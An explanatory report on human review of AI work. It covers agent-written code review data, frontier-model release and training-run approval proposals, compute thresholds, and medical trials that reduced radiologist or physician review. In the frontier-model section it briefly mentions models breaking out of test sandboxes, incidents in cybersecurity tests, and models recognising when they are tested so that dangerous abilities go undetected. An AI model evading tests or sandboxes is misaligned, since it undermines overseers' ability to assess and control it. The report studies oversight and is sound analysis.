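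Researchers have to look at what happens after code is merged to learn whether review prevents faults. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with the same number of human-written ones. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

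That is reassuring about the code that projects accepted, but it does not show that reviewers made it safe. The agents may have written few faults to begin with, or worked on easier tasks. A project could measure the effect of review by randomly assigning similar low-risk changes to be merged with or without it, then counting the later faults in each group. Planting errors, as experiments do, would more directly measure the share that reviewers catch. The studies by Mazloomzadeh, Duma, Chowdhury and their colleagues all drew on AIDev, so they are not independent.

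### Longer waits inside companies

Company records show that review has become slower. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University compared more than 700 companies before and after they adopted AI coding tools, using data from 2021 to March 2026. After agents were introduced, pull requests rose by 23% and the average time from submission to merging rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The study found no statistically significant increase in completed software.

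Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) also reports that the share of employees reviewing code grew by 14%. With total employment roughly unchanged, pull requests per reviewer rose by only about 8% (1.23/1.14), so much of the delay must have come from something other than the number of requests. One likely cause is that reviewers sent changes back for correction nearly twice as often and comments per change rose by 35%. The backlog would also grow. With 23% more pull requests, each open 49% longer, about 83% more would be open at any time if those averages held steady (1.23 × 1.49).

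Another company avoided some of this delay by reviewing less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company came close to the target in April 2026, but by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. AI reviewed more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

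The company reversed or fixed merged changes no more often than before. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers made up for the reduction. But the company could reverse or fix a faulty change only after someone noticed the fault, and some security flaws stay hidden for years.

Pearson, of the software company LinearB, writes in *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't* that agent-written pull requests wait 5.3 times longer before a reviewer picks them up. AI-assisted changes are also 2.6 times larger, which may make reviewers reluctant to start. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that the best-performing organisations merged 79% of agent-written changes within 30 days, compared with 92% of human-written ones. Weaker organisations merged 37% of agent-written changes.

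These waits and Agarwal and colleagues' finding that agent-written changes merged faster than people's in every month studied can both be true, because time to merge excludes changes that are never merged. By early 2026, the median time to merge was two to three hours for agents' changes and about eight hours for people's. Suppose a team merges six agent-written changes within an hour and leaves four untouched for two weeks before closing them. The median time to merge is under an hour, but the average wait for attention across all ten is more than five days.

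In an open-source project, the person who ran the agent may be able to merge its work immediately, whereas many companies require a colleague's approval. Automated review was also less prominent in Chen and Stratton's data. By March 2026, 80% of the companies in that data used some form of it, but AI took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests.

The vendors have an interest in the results. LinearB sells automated code review, and Pearson's article ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The source of the figures is also unclear, since Pearson gives the sample as more than 8 million pull requests and ETN gives it as 2.7 million. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, introduced an earlier draft of their study by saying that pull requests were moving through the process faster, but the later analysis found that they were moving more slowly.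 Chen and Stratton's figures are more credible than a vendor's own because their study compared each company with itself over time, though other changes at the companies may have contributed to the delay.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, news outlets reported that Amazon had responded to outages by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied having such a rule. The reports are therefore poor evidence that a large company found mandatory approval necessary, and they contain no data on how such a rule would work.

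The reported rule could soon cover almost every code change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored by the end of the study. If only senior engineers could approve those, a small group would have to review nearly all of the company's changes, and delays would grow sharply as that group neared its capacity. Engineers could also avoid the rule by not disclosing that they had used AI.

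### What developers say about the burden

Reviewers do not generally object to code just because AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said their willingness to review it depended on how the contributor presented it. They wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence of testing beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Without these, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and whether it is safe, which the contributor should have done. Rahman and colleagues call this missing work "reviewability debt".

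Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have particular reason to resent reviewing AI-written code. In a Linux Foundation report, respondents described a quarter of pull requests as low-quality "AI slop", according to TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time*. Only 61% of respondents said they reviewed their code in detail before submitting it. But 71% of maintainers agreed that AI had made it easier for people to start contributing.

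Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports that technology leaders surveyed by New Relic rated AI-written code above their own staff's work at review, and that most teams often released it without checking every line. But the leaders said it caused nearly twice as many critical problems in use as human-written code that colleagues had reviewed. Some engineers reported losing up to a third of their week to repairs. New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so it benefits from the message that review is not enough. The survey also conflicts with the bug comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues and the steady rate of reversals at He and colleagues' company. Both of those relied on records rather than managers' impressions, but neither would capture every failure in a live system.

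Agarwal and colleagues used AI to analyse a sample of 3,100 articles and online discussions. Some writers argued that AI could take over review entirely, while others feared that programmers would stop understanding their own projects. The researchers conclude that the effect of AI agents depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review. This theory is based on opinions, some of them from vendors, and still needs testing.

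Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose them and 74% required human involvement. Fewer than one in ten of the 1,000 projects therefore had that last requirement in writing.

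## Human approval of training runs, releases and AI-led research

Code review covers one change at a time, but companies that build advanced AI also make a few much larger decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release the finished model. They mostly make these decisions under rules they wrote themselves. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such rules in 2025 and noted that most of this risk management remains voluntary.

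### How a company decides to release a model

A *system card* is a developer's public account of how it tested a model and what risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows what such a decision involves.

Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rated the risk of the model dangerously speeding up AI research as low, because the model remained much less capable than the company's human researchers. METR, an independent evaluator, reached findings consistent with this. But after incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe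 from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low".

The result was a conditional release. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Anthropic also publishes a longer argument about risk, the *Risk Report* (August 2026), which includes a review before staff use a model internally and Claude's assessment of the company's reasoning. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer signs off a risk assessment before each more powerful training run. This is stage approval, although the officer works for the company that wants to train the model.

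Three outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. The public may still be unable to check outside testers' reasoning. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

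These decisions depend heavily on judgement, because tests often fail to settle the question. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had already reached the top of most tests of its ability to work alone, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues say this could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often said that they suspected a test, according to Help Net Security.

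People can also interpret the same evidence differently. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the new model fell short of the higher threshold for biological weapons, but rejected its conclusion that the model was also below the threshold for AI-led research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times faster. The estimate was for a stronger internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close. Under an approval rule, someone would have the final say in such a dispute, but they would have to decide without the missing evidence.

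### Proposals for compulsory approval

The strictest proposal came from the International Dialogue on AI Safety held in Beijing in March 2024. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed on several limits for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and assistance. They counted building a new system of similar or greater ability as self-improvement.

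The difficulty is deciding how small an improvement can be and still need approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. Freedom Bunker reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. The Beijing rule requires approval of almost everything the company does if each of those changes counts as self-improvement. Amodei says no AI can build its successor alone, so the rule would never yet have applied if it covered only models that do that.

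Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law meant to fall between these extremes. The leading companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test it, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait.

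Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of which is law, would also create compulsory checks. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

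The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, while the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports requiring audits and risk reports but can't see how to stop a company from complying with the wording of the rule while ignoring its purpose.

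China already requires approval for some research before it begins. Under its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, an ethics committee normally has 30 days to decide on a project. The committee usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the work, and it approves a project as a whole, so researchers don't need a new decision for each experiment. Outside experts must then re-examine projects on a high-risk list within about another 30 days. The list includes systems that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems that affect safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI.

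| Proposal or rule | Who decides | What has to wait | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | A person, not specified | Any AI copying or improving itself | Depends on what counts as an improvement |
| Amodei's waiting period | Set by law; an agency could extend it | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 60 to 90 days per model |
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Release | However long the regulator takes |
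| SAFE AI Act draft | Federal regulator | Whatever the regulator blocks or slows | Depends on the limits it sets |
| White House Accord | Outside auditors report; the company decides | Nothing | No required wait |
| China's ethics review | Ethics committee, then outside experts for listed projects | The start of a research project | About 30 or 60 days |

### How much time approval would take

How much an approval requirement slows AI development depends on what developers can do while they wait. If a regulator needed 60 days to approve each release, customers would get every model 60 days later, but the company could keep developing the next one, so new models would still arrive as often as before. A hold on training or internal use is more likely to slow progress because it interferes with development.

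The regulator would also need enough staff. If six companies each submitted five models a year, it would have 30 to review. A team that took 60 days per model could review about six a year, so five teams would be busy all year, and a backlog would form whenever several companies finished models at the same time.

Amodei's waiting period is long compared with the interval between new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, published the system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, at intervals of 84 and 69 days. If each model had counted as significantly more capable, a 60- to 90-day wait would have ended about when the next model was ready, and Anthropic's researchers would usually have been working with the previous generation.

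Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement to an AI model. The wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

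The second milestone slips by more than one wait because several generations of models each have to wait, but by less than the sum of the waits because people and older models would continue research during each one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short and supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, three times the delay Lifland estimates for the later milestone.

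In its other voluntary delay, Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Lifland's model estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. Both could be right, since a model can arrive weeks late without delaying the rest of the company's research by as much.

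A few approvals a year are therefore affordable even if each is slow. Approval of every experiment is a different matter, as the following illustrative figures show:

| What a person approves | Time the work takes | Wait for approval | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major training run | 90 days | 5 days | 6% |
| A large experiment | 2 days | 1 day | 50% |
| An agent's small experiment | 1 hour | 4 hours | 400% |

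Reviewers would soon run out of time, even if agents worked on something else while they waited for approval. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which Fable coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build an operating system. If a laboratory ran 1,000 agents on AI research and each proposed five experiments a day, reviewing every proposal for ten minutes would take 833 hours a day, or 104 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would see 48 proposals a day, and the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment had become much less careful by their fiftieth request.

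A laboratory could reduce this burden as China's ethics committees do, by having a person approve a whole programme of experiments and limit its computing power. The agents would need new approval only to exceed that limit or change the programme's aim. Reviewers would have time to read the results, but they could miss a dangerous experiment that fell within the approved programme.

Political delay may matter more than any of these waits. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic would release about seven more models in that time if it kept up its pace from June to November 2026.

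Governments can act faster without a standing process, but the result may be arbitrary. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a weakness in Fable's safeguards. On the seventh day of the shutdown, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that Anthropic could not make the fix the administration demanded without also removing much of the model's ability to write code. Amodei proposes a defined administrative procedure for such decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

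### Which training runs should count

Rules for advanced AI often apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 chips would take about 58 days to reach it. A company can estimate a model's total training computation before training starts, which makes this measure convenient for rules about training runs.

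The threshold of 10²⁶ operations now looks too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, adds in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability. A law that applied only above the threshold could therefore have missed those models.

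However, Anthropic's statement says "most", not "all", and a commenter in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that it is compatible with Fable and Mythos having used more. The threshold might therefore still cover the strongest models while missing others that are nearly as capable. The original post raised a problem for international agreements, which often depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. If capable models need less computation than governments assumed, more of the world's clusters are large enough to train one.

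Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply only to companies that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These conditions would exempt universities and small firms, even a small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

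A lower threshold means more approvals. If a company uses *C* operations a year for training and the threshold is *T*, the number of runs that need approval can't exceed:

C / T

A company using an illustrative 10²⁷ operations a year could make at most 10 training runs at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 100 at a threshold of 10²⁵. If every experiment above 10²¹ operations needed approval, it could need up to a million approvals a year. The actual numbers would be lower because many runs would be larger or smaller than the threshold. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the capable models, but lowering it means more routine work needs approval.

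OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring *pretraining loss* instead, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. A lower loss is taken to mean a better model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to his figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A minimum permitted loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

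Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, the speed of AI-led research and outside auditors inside companies. These indicate the danger better, but many of the results arrive only after training. A rule about which runs may begin still needs a forecast, and the amount of computation planned for a run remains useful for making one, despite its faults.

A limit on research as a whole also requires someone to decide which work improves capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They treat activities that need little computation as negligible. Most small experiments would then not need human approval, although one of them could still contain an important idea.

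### Whether people can judge AI-led research

Approving an experiment requires some sense of whether it is worthwhile and safe. If AI systems could assess this more accurately than people, a human approver might only slow good research down.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) compared AI models' preferences with experts' labels on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it, so general progress in AI had not improved models' judgement on this test.

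The results give only modest support for keeping people involved in choosing research. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have been little better than guessing. A person would also disagree with the experts' label on nearly one pair in four, and an approver who made that many mistakes would reject a lot of good proposals.

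The test also treats experts' opinions as the correct answers. A model that recognised a good idea the experts had overlooked would lose a point for it. To learn whether people or machines judge research better, someone would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and compare the results. That would be expensive, and it might take years to find out whether a safety method works.

TASTE does not measure whether reviewers can recognise a dangerous proposal. A reviewer who is poor at choosing the better of two proposals may still notice that an experiment gives an agent access it shouldn't have. The strongest case for a human approver may be that people, rather than the systems under review, should decide how much risk to accept.

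### Delay as a cost and as the purpose

Most objections to human review are that delay causes losses, which in medicine could include lives. Amodei shares this concern, although he wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also lists new cures and faster economic growth among the benefits that a slowdown could postpone.

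Competition is the other common objection. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited alone could lose its lead to a rival, and a country that did could lose a security advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that strict rules would also protect large companies that can afford lawyers, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check.

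ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges part of the security argument. Chinese companies learn from American models, for example by training on their outputs. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind the US on publicly released models, but would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies waited longer to release new models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or widen.

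Limits on the use of AI in research would set the US back more, because they would slow American development directly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual seven-month estimate of the US lead to allow for unreleased models. If China didn't slow down at all, Lifland's delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between two-fifths and just over half of that nine-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose a large part of its lead but probably not all of it.

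Supporters of pacing want the rule because of the delay it causes. In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

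The two sides could agree on how much harm a delay would do and still disagree about the rule. Suppose that advanced AI would save a million lives a year once it arrived, so that a three-month delay would lose 250,000 lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.025 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether a three-month delay would achieve it. The delay might not reduce the risk at all if companies spent the time only on preparing a larger training run.

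Others think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Lifland wants a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

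Human approval is an unreliable way to delay AI development. Review may take a day or a year, and a company can shorten it by hiring more reviewers or encouraging them to approve faster. A fixed waiting period or a limit on computing power gives a more predictable delay and needs fewer reviewers. Human judgement is more useful for deciding when such a limit should begin or end. The IFP proposes setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. Once a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as putting existing AI to use.

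## Medical trials that reduced or removed human review

Medicine has the best field evidence on human review because some health programmes changed how much review they required and measured the results.

### Sweden's breast-screening trial

In many breast-screening programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists, who read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer.

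The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

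About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If 90 of every 100 examinations get one reading and 10 get two, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. The trial reported a 44.2% reduction in reading workload.

The table combines the main results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) with the detection rates from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

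| Measure | Meaning | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | Per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | Cancers per 1,000 women that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

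The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. This is the closest available measure of the cancers that screening missed, although some interval cancers are too small to see, or do not yet exist, when the woman is screened. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised this rate by no more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

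Sensitivity improved mostly because AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. With AI support, screening found 6.4 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 found at screening plus 1.55 interval cancers), or 80.5%. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, so most of the extra ones were probably cancers that would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but others may receive treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the place where they began, which is somewhat reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to stay harmless.

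A radiologist still read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so the trial supports reducing human review but not removing it. It also tested single reading and software help together, and its results don't show how single readers would have done without the software. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Some single readers in MASAI may have been misled too, but if so, the software's help in finding other cancers made up for their mistakes.

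Cancer detection was higher with AI in two national programmes, though neither result comes from a randomised trial. In Denmark, reading workload fell by a third, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and false positives fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and radiologists did not recall more women for further tests.

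### Removing the last radiologist

The obvious next step would be for nobody to read the mammograms that score 1 to 9. In a study using Norwegian screening data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. This suggests that if radiologists read only the mammograms with the top score, they would miss 6.5% of these cancers even with the newer version.

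Suppose screening finds six cancers per 1,000 women and 900 of the 1,000 mammograms score below 10. With the newer version of the software, those 900 would include about 0.4 of the six cancers, so radiologists would read roughly 2,300 low-scoring mammograms for each cancer they found, compared with about 1,160 with the older version. As the software improves, reading the same number of low-scoring mammograms finds fewer cancers, although a health service may still think finding one cancer is worth 2,300 readings.

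Extra attention to the top-scoring mammograms might achieve more. The older and newer versions of the software each gave the top score to about 45% of the women whom radiologists had cleared but who later had an interval cancer.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closer to testing AI alone. One radiologist working with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. But two radiologists also read every mammogram, so the result for AI alone is a calculation of what it would have found. No woman was cleared on the basis of the AI's reading alone.

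### Eye screening without a clinician's reading

Software can screen people for eye damage caused by diabetes without a clinician having to interpret the photographs. People with diabetes need regular checks because early damage to the retina often has no symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which does this check in an ordinary doctor's surgery. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

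Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them, along with about 81 of the 900 healthy patients. Specialists would then examine 168 people instead of 1,000 and could correct the false alarms. The software would miss the other 13 people with the disease, and nobody would correct those errors until their next test.

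Human review therefore continues only for patients the software refers. Skipping review for the others is easier to accept in eye screening than it would be for the CT tool that looks for bleeding in the head, because retinal damage usually progresses slowly enough for next year's test to catch some of the cases the software fails to detect. Many patients also miss their specialist eye examinations, and without the software they might not be tested at all.

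Letting software clear patients without human review can save specialists a lot of time. Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues randomly assigned clinic days at an eye hospital in Bangladesh to use autonomous AI software or not (*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, 2023). Patients the software cleared did not need to see the specialist. On days with the software, the clinic completed 1.59 appointments per specialist per hour for patients with diabetes, about 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. The trial did not measure whether patients' sight was better later on. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software.

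### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to remove human review gradually. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common medicines, but not controlled substances or injections. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

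Sources differ on when physicians stop reviewing each renewal before it is issued. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on a Politico story, puts the threshold at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The signed contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, sets it at the first 250 patients, whatever medicine they take. Under the contract, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the software issues it. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

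The contract's list of medicines has at least nine classes, so a threshold of 250 for each class would require physicians to check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. A single threshold of 250 patients across about 190 medicines would average little more than one patient per medicine, and many of those patients will be taking the most common ones. The software could then begin renewing some of the less common medicines without a physician ever having checked how it handles them.

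The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, in addition to reaching 250 patients, before it moves to the second phase. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

Utah has since approved similar pilots, including one by Legion, whose software must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. Another, by Nolla Health, prescribes creams and gels for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how that pilot reduces human review.

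| Pilot | Reviewed before the prescription goes out | Reviewed afterwards | Later samples | Required agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure set |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | Not reported |

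### How often physicians agreed with the software

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Several different agreement rates are in circulation because they measure different things.

The highest figure, 99.2%, comes from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care appointments, not from the pilot. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, which compared the software's treatment plans with clinicians'. In the same study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases.

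Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the software did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called its other decisions overly cautious.

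For every 1,000 requests, these percentages give roughly the following numbers, assuming that the 69% applies to every case in which the software did not recommend renewal:

| | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Software did not recommend renewal | 193 | 87 |

The software and the first physician therefore agreed in about 85% of cases, which is lower than any of the headline figures. In over half of the disagreements, the software was too cautious, which takes up a physician's time but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

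The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because a second physician looked only at cases in which the first had not approved the renewal. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed a sample of the approved renewals, some would probably have wanted more information about those too. Even 97% would not meet the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, if the state counts agreement the same way for both.

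At least one physician was satisfied with 97% of the 720 renewals that the software recommended, which leaves about 22 that satisfied neither. In the first phase, a physician can stop these before they reach the pharmacy. In the third phase, a monthly check of 5–10% of renewals would include one or two of the 22, probably after the patient had started taking the medicine.

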